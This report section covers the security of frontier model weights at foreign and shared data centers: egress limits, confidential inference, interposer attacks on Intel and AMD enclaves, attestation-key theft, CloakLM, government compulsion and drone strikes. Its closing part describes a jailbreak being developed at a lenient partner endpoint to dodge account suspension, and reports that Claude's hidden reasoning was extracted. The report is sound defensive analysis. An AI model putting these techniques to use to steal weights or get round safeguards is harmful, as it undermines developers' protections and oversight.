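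A tight egress limit can delay or block answers to paying customers, especially when demand rises suddenly, but a limit set for the busiest hour leaves spare capacity that a thief could use at night. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, propose compressing the answers so that a lower limit can support the same service. Using a language model tuned to the topic, they losslessly compressed text to about a tenth of its size. At the invented site, this would reduce the limit from 4 MB a second to 0.4 MB, and a thief using all of it would need 29 days instead of 2.9 to send an uncompressed copy of the weights. But the machine that decompresses the text has to reproduce the same model calculations exactly, so mismatched chips can make an answer unreadable.

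They also tested a much stricter arrangement, in which the strongest model sends no text. A weaker model writes the answer and asks the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the protected site. A developer could in principle keep its best model at a few well-guarded sites at home and put only the weaker one abroad.

The loss of quality would be large. Rinberg and colleagues used Claude Haiku as the weaker model and Claude Opus as the stronger one, on problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right. With ten yes-or-no answers from Opus, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from a set of 12 problems, and Haiku solved 67% of that set when it answered its own questions. Opus could also see the correct solutions while answering, which it wouldn't be able to do in real use. The tests covered only mathematics,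 science and code, where a yes-or-no question usually has a clear answer.

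## Physical access to machines in foreign and shared data centers

Egress limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. A remote attacker has to get in through network-connected software, but a technician with a badge can open a server, take a drive, swap a part or attach a device to the wiring. Network monitoring may miss all of this.

### What people in the building can reach

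A serving site stores the weights in a file on a drive. When the service starts, the server reads that file into its main memory and sends it over internal wiring to the GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation. The weights stay in GPU memory while the service runs. Encrypting the drive protects only the stored file, so a thief inside the building might try to take the weights from the memory or the wiring instead.

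Technicians have good reasons to open the machines. The landlord of a rented building controls the doors, cameras, power and cooling, so it can let someone in or shut everything down. A neighboring tenant has no right to open another company's rack but may be close enough for a side-channel attack, which involves measuring a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS lists side-channel attacks among the neglected threats to AI data centers. It thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them, though outsiders can hardly check because the designs are secret.

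Attackers can also tamper with a part before it reaches the site. IAPS warns of backdoors in cables, cooling and power systems, and considers components made in China especially risky. This risk depends more on where the parts come from than on where they are installed, so a site in Virginia that buys the same equipment faces the same risk.

### Shared buildings abroad and at home

*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) argues that spies could exploit colocation, in which several companies rent racks in one building and share its electricity, cooling and network connections. Shah was a national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman was an AI engineer in the federal government. By their figures, colocation accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of its computing capacity. American and Chinese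 companies are competing for scarce space in the same Southeast Asian markets, and landlords rarely advertise who else is in the building. A developer's racks could therefore be inches from those of a Chinese company bound by China's intelligence laws.

Data centers swap servers constantly, and short-term local contractors often do the work. Shah and Feldman think that a technician or tenant with regular access could easily get past keycard doors, cameras and access logs, then plant surveillance equipment or replace components with altered ones. In a shared data center, one tenant can also sometimes see into or disrupt another's systems through flaws in GPUs, in cooling and management systems, or in the software that divides a machine among customers.

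These figures don't show how many copies of frontier models are in shared buildings. If colocation has only a fifth of the capacity, most chips are elsewhere, and a developer that fills a whole hall shares it with no other tenant. Shah and Feldman cite no case in which another tenant stole weights. But a cloud company may itself rent space in a shared building, so a developer that uses its service has to ask whether it does.

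Most of the argument applies equally to a shared data center in the United States. Contractors swap servers there too, the cooling software has the same flaws, and Shah and Feldman acknowledge that tampering is "possible anywhere in the world". They consider it much easier overseas because oversight is weaker, but they offer no measurements. The clearest difference is that US officials can block foreign ownership or ban suspect equipment at home, but not in Kuala Lumpur. In 2024 they shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. They don't always use these powers, though. The Commerce Department drafted restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to US data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026.

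### How confidential inference works

Confidential computing is the main technical defense against people who control the machines. It uses an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that even the computer's own operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could use one to run a secret model on another company's hardware:

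1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the site. The site can keep it in ordinary cloud storage, because nobody can read it without the key.
2. The host machine starts the enclave with a program that can load and run models. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this software.
3. The enclave sends an attestation, signed by the hardware, to a service that holds the key. The attestation contains the fingerprint and a temporary public key, which lets others encrypt messages that only this enclave can read.
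4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they are correct, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary key and sends it to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads them for use.
6. Prompts enter and answers leave through a fixed channel, the enclave's only connection to the outside.

The GPUs need protection as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU produces its own attestation and the machine encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for those links only after the whole chain of attestations has passed. A developer can attach AI chips that lack such features to an enclave on the main processor, but the weights then travel to the chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this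 arrangement is "not airtight". A developer that rents different chips in different regions may therefore have weaker protection in some of them.

A developer also has to decide who runs the key service. The easiest choice is the cloud company that hosts the site, but that company could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could do the same with one edit to the access policy. The developer can avoid both risks by running the service on its own machines, but it then has to secure the connection and build the service well, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult. The service can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND as effectively requiring this at SL4 and SL5.

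If the developer runs the key service in its home state, a machine abroad has to get the key from home each time it loads the weights. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when weights are being loaded. They also advise against protecting too many copies with one key, and a developer could follow that advice by giving each site its own key. However, an attacker who took over the central service could still unlock the weights at every site.

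### What confidential inference leaves exposed

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many remaining risks. The hardware or its software may have flaws, including some that an attacker can exploit only with physical access. Someone may have tampered with a component at the factory or on the way to the site. An attacker may steal the keys that sign attestations. An attacker can also copy the encrypted weights and keep them until the key leaks or better computers can break the encryption.

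The developer can also make mistakes, such as allowing the enclave to run in a debugging mode that lets outsiders look inside, or letting too many people edit the key service's rules. If it leaves an old version of the enclave program on the approved list after someone has found a flaw in it, an attacker could start that version and use the flaw to get the weights. An intruder on the computer that builds the program could add code that leaks the weights at every site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that others can repeat exactly, so the host and developer can each confirm that the finished program matches the source code.

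Protecting individual GPUs does not protect the connections between them, which matter because a large model needs many GPUs at once. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that Nvidia's system encrypts links within a group of GPUs no larger than one rack, but not traffic between racks, and that a single unprotected machine in the cluster breaks the security guarantee. They cite slowdowns of roughly 10% to 20% from confidential computing and believe that most inference runs without it.

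The major cloud companies nevertheless sell confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance among possible security projects, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring the technology into production on Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS. Gekker and colleagues call the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial".

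### Attacks on protected hardware

In the fall of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the enclaves of Intel and AMD server processors. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a processor and its memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
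| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Attestation keys on Intel; other secret keys on AMD |

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are confidential computing features. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack, and KU Leuven says attackers could reach the machine through data center maintenance staff or government surveillance. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap from secondhand electronics. The team then extended the work to newer machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000.

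The attacks work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Someone monitoring the wiring can learn which ciphertext corresponds to which value, then recognize a secret when the processor uses it. Intel's older protection for personal computers changed the encryption at every write, but Chuang and colleagues note that it supported only 512 MB of memory, compared with 1 TB for the server version. Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a workaround, says that waiting for better hardware is "not realistic as of 2026".

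Neither AMD nor Intel has promised a fix for the three attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both place the attacks outside what SEV-SNP is meant to withstand. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope, and confirms that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD has sometimes addressed attacks outside its stated scope. In December 2025, it released updates against a different attack that also required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

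The makers' position is reasonable when the company running the data center is trustworthy, because they expect that company to keep attackers away from the machines. A developer that adopts confidential computing because it doesn't trust the company can't rely on it to do this.

An attacker also needs more than brief access to the server. Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system so that the data they wanted would pass through the one memory channel they were watching. A visiting contractor probably doesn't have that much control over the software, but the company running the site does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says TEE.fail takes 15 minutes. It calls the attack "loud" because someone has to get the equipment past the guards, install it and retrieve the data, and several people would know. KU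 Leuven, however, warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. Both could be right, since an attack that several employees know about may leave no record on the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

Some attacks on enclaves don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious cloud host could read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations. It worked every time and required no code inside the customer's enclave. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret from which an AMD Milan server processor derives its attestation key. A host's system administrators can therefore be as dangerous as its technicians, whichever country they work in.

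### One stolen attestation key

For a developer with many sites, the theft of an attestation key is probably the worst of these results. Chuang and colleagues used the keys they stole to sign false attestations for unprotected machines. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, which let them run work on unprotected GPUs while passing Nvidia's checks. They attacked blockchain systems and a toolkit for running software in enclaves, and didn't try to steal a commercial model. But if a developer's key service relied on the same checks, a thief with the encrypted weights might be able to get the decryption key sent to an unprotected computer.

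That computer wouldn't have to be at any of the developer's sites. If the key service accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, the thief could in principle buy a server, take as long as needed to extract its attestation key, and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights. Guarding the developer's sites well wouldn't prevent this, although the thief would still need to reach the key service and obtain an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from the least secure site.

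The developer can close much of this gap by keeping a list of approved processors, which records the identity of each processor at its sites, and refusing to send the key to any other. Chuang and colleagues propose such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a secure data center, and report that several blockchain projects were introducing both. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar scheme in which an organization vouches for particular machines. A list of approved machines makes attestation keys from other people's servers useless, but it doesn't help if the thief opens a server on the list, so the developer still depends on whoever looks after that server.

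### Hiding the layout of weights in GPU memory

Even with confidential computing on, the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory. Nvidia's hardware controls which programs can read that memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. Jain and colleagues warn that someone with physical access to the chip might get around the controls and read the weights.

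The CloakLM system makes a raw copy of the memory harder to use. Ordinary serving software puts a model's layers next to one another in a predictable order. CloakLM loads them in random order and scatters them across the memory in 2 MB pieces, while keeping a private record that lets the model run normally. It can rearrange the pieces from time to time, and it fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

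To test this, the researchers copied a GPU's memory and tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. With ordinary software, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. This is unsurprising for a trial-and-error search, because 64 MB makes 32 pieces, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

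A real thief could take the copy home and work on it for months, not just eight hours. They might also look for statistical patterns that show which pieces belong together instead of trying every order. The study didn't test that. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually find a way around the defense. They say they aim to make theft more expensive, ideally more expensive than training an equivalent model.

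The measured costs of CloakLM are low:

- It caused no measurable delay in producing answers, provided it rearranged the memory no more than about once every 1,000 steps.
- Each rearrangement took about 1.5 seconds per GPU.
- The extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. At that rate, loading the 1 TB model from the earlier invented example would take about 18 minutes longer, or less if many GPUs loaded their shares at the same time.

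The extra traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB over the wiring from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. A thief with access for a whole night shift would still have plenty of time.

CloakLM is a research prototype. Jain and colleagues tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion weights, running on Nvidia L40S GPUs, which have far less memory than the chips that serve the largest models. They simulated the wiring attack in software, using a small image-type network rather than a language model. CloakLM also requires a trustworthy operating system and drivers, since anyone who controls them can read the private record of where the pieces are. It could help against a neighbor or a technician with a probe, but not against a host company that controls the machine's software.

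### Devices that never release weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious idea, the secure weight module (SWM), a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computation inside, with only a narrow interface for prompts and answers. Enclaves depend on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system or drivers and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. If it detected an attempt to open it, it would erase its secrets.

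Banks and other organizations already keep encryption keys in sealed devices of this kind, but an SWM would have to contain the equivalent of a full GPU. Its designers would also have to limit how much an attacker could learn from its answers, and there is no established way to do that for AI models. Existing standards for tamper-resistant devices were not designed for attacks by the most capable states. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against such attackers would take 18 months to 4 years, and Gekker and colleagues consider the full device "likely several years away from production readiness". They suggest that it should slow a model by less than 10%, but this is a target that nobody has tested, because no such device has been built.

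SWMs came eighth in importance in the same ranking that put confidential computing fourth. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI companies and could profit from more spending in this area. RAND had independent reviewers check the agenda for bias.

A working SWM would be especially useful abroad because its security would depend little on the honesty of the people around it. Someone at the site could still unplug it, and a rival could still train its own model on the served model's answers.

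### What a developer can bring to someone else's building

A developer can run some of these protections itself from another country, but most of them still depend on something at the site.

| Protection | What the developer can control | What it needs from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, with a key service at home | The file, the key and the rules for releasing it | Nothing while the file is only in storage |
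| Confidential computing | The enclave program and the attestation checks | Suitable hardware that nobody has tampered with |
| A list of approved machines | The list | Honest records of which machines are there and who opens them |
| CloakLM | The software | An honest operating system and drivers |
| A secure weight module, if someone builds one | The device and its keys | Power, cooling and a network connection |
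| Guards, staff checks and inspection of parts | Contract terms and audits | Nearly everything |

Confidential computing is worth using at a site that belongs to someone else. Without it, an administrator may be able to copy the weights just by logging in. When it works, the administrator has to know of an unpatched flaw or get someone to attach equipment to the machine. This lowers q, the chance of theft through that site's particular weaknesses, by an amount that depends on who controls physical access to the machines.

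The host company's guards and cameras help protect the weights from a bribed technician, but the guards may let an attacker in if the company itself wants the weights or a government can order it to help. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 include hardware protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their current processors don't provide enough of this protection, so a site that uses them would need strong physical security to compensate.

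A developer can negotiate for some of that security. Shah and Feldman recommend controlling who enters, screening staff and checking incoming hardware, and they say companies should at least find out who their neighbors are. The developer could also insist on a separate locked room and send its own technicians to do repairs. Fitting an interposer normally requires shutting the server down to remove a memory module. The key service could therefore keep the weights locked on any machine that goes offline unexpectedly until someone the developer trusts has looked inside it.

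## What governments can compel, seize or cut off

A government that wants something from a serving site can order the company running it to help, rather than break in. If the company refuses, the government can fine it, prosecute local staff or send police to the building. A government can often issue orders to a developer that only sells access in the country, but a site gives the government machines and people to act against.

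Most of the laws and cases below concern customers' data, so it takes some guesswork to say how they would apply to weights.

### Ordering disclosure

In 2016, a US appeals court ruled that investigators could not use a warrant to make Microsoft hand over data it had stored on a server in Ireland. Congress reversed this with the CLOUD Act of 2018. A provider under US jurisdiction now has to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored, as *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) explains.

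Many other countries have similar powers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), more than 60 countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Each must be able to order anyone on its territory to hand over specified computer data that person controls, with no exception for data stored abroad.

A developer that opens a business in a country may give that country's courts power over copies of the weights held in other countries. If the developer already has a sales office there, opening a site to serve the weights may therefore add little to its legal exposure. The site mainly makes an order easier to enforce.

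The CLOUD Act covers communications and information about customers. That could include a developer's weights if the developer rents machines from a cloud company, because the developer is then a customer and the weights are among the files it stores there. The Act doesn't clearly cover weights that a developer keeps on its own machines. The convention's term "computer data" seems broad enough to include weights. Both laws serve criminal investigations, and a US warrant for the contents of an account requires probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a specific crime. Police might have grounds to ask for weights if, for example, they suspected a developer of training a model on illegal images.

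Intelligence laws can reach further, and China's National Intelligence Law is the usual example. Mondaq describes concerns in Canada, the US and elsewhere that Chinese security laws let the government compel organizations in China to help with spying. Those concerns were about TikTok users' data. A Western developer with no site in China is more likely to be exposed through a Chinese-owned landlord or supplier at a site elsewhere.

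### Ordering a technical change

A British minister can order a company to change its technology before anyone has asked for a particular person's data. Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* provides for "technical capability notices", which require postal and telecommunications operators to be able to help with future surveillance warrants. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. A notice can require an operator to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. The minister can also give a notice to a company outside the UK, and require work outside the UK, even if the company has no site in the UK.

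The UK gave Apple such a notice over iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read their accounts even under a lawful order. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. The government refused to confirm the notice for almost two years, until a tribunal confirmed it on November 19, 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). A government spokesperson then said the notice only required Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

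The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Their judgment also describes pressure from the US, Apple's home country. In August 2025, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that the UK had issued a new order in September.

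The Apple notice concerned customers' files, and a similar notice to an AI company would more naturally target chatbot conversations than the weights. The company would first have to count as a telecommunications operator under the Act. A government with broader powers could demand changes to the model's behavior, such as weaker safeguards for its own officials or slanted answers about an election. As with other tampering, global routing could expose users in other countries to these changes.

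### Seizing equipment

Police in most countries can take computers as evidence. In September 2019, German police raided a data center in a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach and took about 200 servers. The investigation concerned criminal websites, but servers that hold AI model weights are just as easy to remove.

A government may find it harder to get the weights than to seize the server. If the developer has set up the drives properly, the weights stored on them are encrypted, and unplugging the machine clears the readable copy from its chips' memory. To get that copy, officials would have to keep the machine running and use physical attacks like those researchers have demonstrated on protected processors. A government has more time than a bribed technician and more control over the building, and it can order the host company's engineers to help.

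An open raid also warns the developer, which can then stop releasing keys to the site. A government that wants the weights would therefore probably do better with a secret order to the host company.

The chips are valuable too. Brookings notes that some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are small enough to smuggle, whereas Cerebras's much larger chips are harder to steal. A government that only wants computing power could take over a site and run an open model there without decrypting the developer's weights.

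### Stopping service

In November 2024, Canada ordered TikTok to close its Canadian business on national security grounds, fearing that China might force TikTok's owner to hand over data. Canadians could still use the app. The Federal Court set the order aside in January 2026 after TikTok challenged it. As this case shows, a host state can order a company to close its local business because of what the company's home state might make it do.

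A developer's home government can also stop service everywhere at once, as the US did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Unlike the other cases here, that order targeted AI models themselves. It did not involve a foreign site, and serving only from the US would not have prevented it.

### When one state orders what another forbids

OVHcloud, a French cloud company, received an order in Canada that French law forbade it to obey. In April 2024, Canadian police demanded subscriber and account data linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, the UK and Australia, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*. They directed the order at OVH's Canadian subsidiary, but court documents cited in heise online's *Canadian Court* show that it had no technical access to the parent company's data in Europe. In September 2025, an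 Ontario judge ordered the French parent to produce the data anyway, because it offered services in Canada and so had a "virtual presence" there.

A French "blocking statute" restricts what companies can give foreign authorities outside official channels. Canada could have requested the records from France under a treaty, and the French government said they were available that way, according to the Canadian Technology Law Association's *Ontario Court orders French company to produce records* (2025). The treaty route is slower because both governments check the request. Canadian prosecutors argued that France rarely enforces the statute, according to privacylawyer.ca (2025), and a review left the Ontario court's order in place.

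The decision's reach is unclear. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, writes that Canadian production orders have no force abroad and that Google, for example, has no legal duty to obey one because it is in California.

A US developer would face a similar conflict if a host state demanded weights that US export rules barred it from handing over. It would have to break one country's law, and would probably break the law of the country where it had less to lose. For most US developers that is the host state, so the US ban might help them refuse. The ban would be less helpful to local employees whom the host state could arrest.

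### Who is able to comply

A host state can put the most pressure on people within its borders, so it matters what those people can access. This table covers four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | What people in the host state could hand over |
|---|---|
| The developer runs the site, and its local staff can use the key | Readable weights |
| A local subsidiary runs the site, and only the parent company abroad can release the key | The machines and an encrypted file |
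| A foreign cloud company runs both the site and the key service | Readable weights, if its local staff can change the key service's rules |
| A local company runs the site and holds the key | Readable weights, even if the developer has no staff in the country |

A subsidiary without a key is the safest of these arrangements for the developer, but in the OVH case the court did not accept the subsidiary's lack of access as an excuse for the parent. A parent that earns money in the host state can still lose that income if it refuses to comply.

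In some "sovereign" clouds, a local company holds the key because customers want protection from American orders. The US government has a harder time commanding that company, but the host state can do so easily, so the developer has to decide which government it trusts more with its weights.

### The March 2026 strikes

A foreign state can also stop service by attacking data centers. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain, according to an AWS statement reported by Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

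AWS divides each Region into Availability Zones, which are separate data centers that can back each other up after a fire or power cut. This works if only one zone fails, but drone strikes in the Emirates disabled two of the three zones there. The third kept running, but some of its services relied on the damaged zones, according to an AWS post quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Three large Emirati banks had serious outages, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, went down, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026).

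Six months later, AWS told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. In March it had reported damage to one facility in Bahrain. By September, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage there spanned several zones, more than AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. Haranas reports that most customers had restarted in other Regions from backups or data they could still copy. AWS gave no date for reopening. Tom's Hardware reported that the Emirates was considering underground data centers.

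A drone strike can destroy the only copy of a customer's records, but a developer that loses one of several serving sites loses computing capacity and keeps the model. It isn't clear whether the damaged buildings held any frontier weights. AWS offered Claude to customers in both countries, but through global routing to other Regions (Basudan, *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic's Claude models*).

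Rerouting doesn't help customers whose data has to stay in the country. Christian points out that some AWS customers in the Gulf had to wait because they could not legally move their data to a working Region. A developer that promises to run inference in the Emirates would have the same problem, because switching to its working copies in Europe would break the promise.

A damaged building might also be easier to steal from, because firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews could get near drives that normally sit behind several locked doors. If the drives are encrypted and the key is in another country, a thief gains little from taking them.

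### Bargaining power over a site

Moving data centers would be expensive, and if the developer can't afford it, a host state may not need to use any of these powers. Brookings warns that host states could gain leverage over American technology and economic decisions as more of the US AI industry comes to depend on foreign data centers. They could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

Suppose a site brings in $2 billion a year and would take two years to replace, and the developer could move a quarter of its traffic to spare chips elsewhere. Closing the site would cost the developer $3 billion in revenue. Once the site is running, the host state can threaten to close it and demand anything that would cost the developer less than that, such as a local copy of a newer model or a say in who repairs the machines. Before construction, the developer could have refused such a demand and built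 elsewhere.

In this example, the host state's leverage falls to $2 billion if the developer can move half its traffic. Spare capacity therefore protects against political pressure as well as drones, but Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce inference capacity is. A developer that rents its chips on a short contract has less to lose from leaving, though the cloud company that built the site may still face the full pressure.

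A government that shuts down or pressures a foreign data center will also find it harder to attract others, and may harm its own businesses if they depend on the model. Brookings compares the danger of relying on foreign data centers to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but thinks AI infrastructure is unlikely to become so concentrated. It focuses mostly on training and research sites, which are harder to replace than sites that only answer requests. Gulf governments also invest in AI infrastructure, which may give them some influence even over companies with no site in the region.

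### Limiting what a host state can do

Keeping the decryption key in the developer's home country helps most when the host state gives its orders to people at the site. Apple could not hand over files when only its users had the keys, and a cloud company likewise can't decrypt model weights when only the developer has the key. But the developer can, since it releases the key whenever a machine loads the model. A state that can't get the weights from the cloud company can therefore put pressure on the developer by targeting its local sales and staff. It can also order a change to the system, as the UK did with Apple.

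A developer could also try to erase weights remotely. A delete command is unreliable because officials can disconnect the building before it arrives. A more reliable method would be for each machine to request authorization every few hours to keep running, and to wipe its memory if it gets no reply. Disconnecting the site would then trigger the erasure, but an accidental network failure would trigger it too. The method also fails if someone has already altered the software or copied the weights. Erasing data that a court has ordered a company to preserve may be a crime, and local staff could face charges.

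Contracts can require a host company to report any government order, challenge it in court and let the developer leave. But a contract can't override the host state's law, and secrecy rules may prevent the host company from reporting an order. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter from two members of the US Congress, which says the UK let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but prohibited it from discussing the issue in further detail with Congress. A contract with the host government itself might entitle the developer to compensation, but that wouldn't make stolen weights secret again.

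Existing treaties give weights little protection. The CLOUD Act lets the US make agreements in which each country removes legal barriers to certain orders from the other. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, these orders must concern serious crime and target specific people or accounts, and foreign orders can't target Americans. A demand for a US developer's weights would probably not qualify. But the agreements don't forbid such a demand, because they leave governments free to issue orders under their own laws. For protection, a developer would need a treaty in which the host state promised not to demand or seize weights.

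A data embassy is a facility abroad to which the host state grants legal immunity like that of a diplomatic building. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and keeps backups of important state registers in a data center there. Luxembourg's officials can't search the servers without Estonia's consent. The arrangement is meant to keep the Estonian state running if it loses its data centers at home. It covers the state's own data, so a private developer would need its home government to negotiate something similar, or a host state whose law gave companies the same protection.

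In 2018, Bahrain issued a decree that lets certain foreign customers' data in its data centers remain subject to the law of the customers' home states. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would allow data centers on its territory to operate under foreign law, including some run by private companies for foreign customers.

Immunity would make a seizure an open breach of a promise rather than a routine police matter, which should deter a host state that wants more foreign investment. It would do much less to deter a secret operation by the host's intelligence service, so the developer would still need to keep its keys elsewhere. Immunity also doesn't bind other countries. Bahrain's decree, for example, did not protect against Iranian drones.

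## Misuse through regional and partner endpoints

Most people who misuse a model have no access to its weights and simply send requests through their own account or a borrowed one. They can reach a server in Virginia from almost anywhere, and a copy of the model in Frankfurt has the same weights and so the same abilities. If the developer closed its foreign sites and served the same customers from its home country, a scammer could send the same requests and get the same help, perhaps after a slightly longer wait.

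Using the same weights at every site is a good reason to treat misuse as a shared risk that extra sites don't multiply. But endpoints can still differ in which customers the seller accepts, what it records and for how long, which filters it runs, and who reviews the alerts.

### What differs between endpoints

Ansari compared what four sellers' documents said in May 2026.

| Seller | Limits and records by region | Other help in tracing misuse |
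|---|---|---|
| AWS | Request logs and a separate usage quota for each region | An identity for each customer and an audit log |
| Google | Separate quotas; logs of requests to other developers' models at regional endpoints only | Audit logs; 90 days of abuse monitoring, or 60 for some of the most capable models |
| OpenAI | No built-in monitoring across regions on its standard platform | 30 days of abuse-monitoring logs by default; some customers can have less kept, or nothing |
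| Anthropic | A choice of "us" or "global", with one quota for both | Identity documents or biometric data in some circumstances |

An investigator who learns of an incident 45 days later might still find records at Google but not, by default, at OpenAI. Google's regional request logs go into a database that the customer owns, so they help a business check on its own staff but do little to catch a customer who misuses the model.

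Filtering also differs between providers. AWS sells a filtering layer that customers configure, and Google lets customers set the thresholds for four kinds of harmful content. OpenAI offers a free classifier that customers have to call themselves, while Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers. A partner's endpoint can be stricter than the developer's own. When Google serves Claude, it checks incoming images for suspected child abuse material with its own classifier, in addition to Anthropic's filtering.

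At Anthropic, a safeguards team decides whether to slow, suspend or close an account. If a cloud company runs the endpoint, its staff may see an alert first. They probably know more than the developer about who pays the bill but less about what the model can do, so an alert that would worry the developer might look routine to them.

Ansari rates the tracking of inference across data centers as "currently deployable", the highest of four readiness grades. The grade is generous, since it requires only that some major provider uses the basic technology. A developer selling through three clouds may still be unable to see all its traffic in one place.

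Most of these differences depend on who sells access to the model. A developer with three cloud partners would have nearly all of them even if its ten sites were all in one country, while a developer that ran its own sites in ten countries could avoid most of them.

### One jailbreak, many endpoints

A jailbreak that works at one endpoint will usually work at every other endpoint with the same weights and safeguards, because each endpoint runs the same calculations on the same text. A jailbreak may fail once and succeed on the next try by chance, but that also happens at a single site. In the theft model's terms, a jailbreak is a shared cause, so adding sites doesn't add more jailbreaks.

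An extra endpoint can give an attacker a safer place to develop a jailbreak. Suppose finding one takes 300 blocked attempts. The developer's service suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, so the attacker would use up 15 accounts there. A partner that suspends accounts only after 500 blocked requests would let the attacker make all 300 attempts from one account. The finished jailbreak might then need only one request at the developer's endpoint, and the developer would not have seen the failed attempts.

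Attackers also learn from one another, or at least arrive at the same methods. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column on the resale of access to American models, reports that Anthropic accused two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using the same trick to recover reasoning that Claude normally hides. Ansari rates output filtering as adequate against the least capable users but not the most capable.

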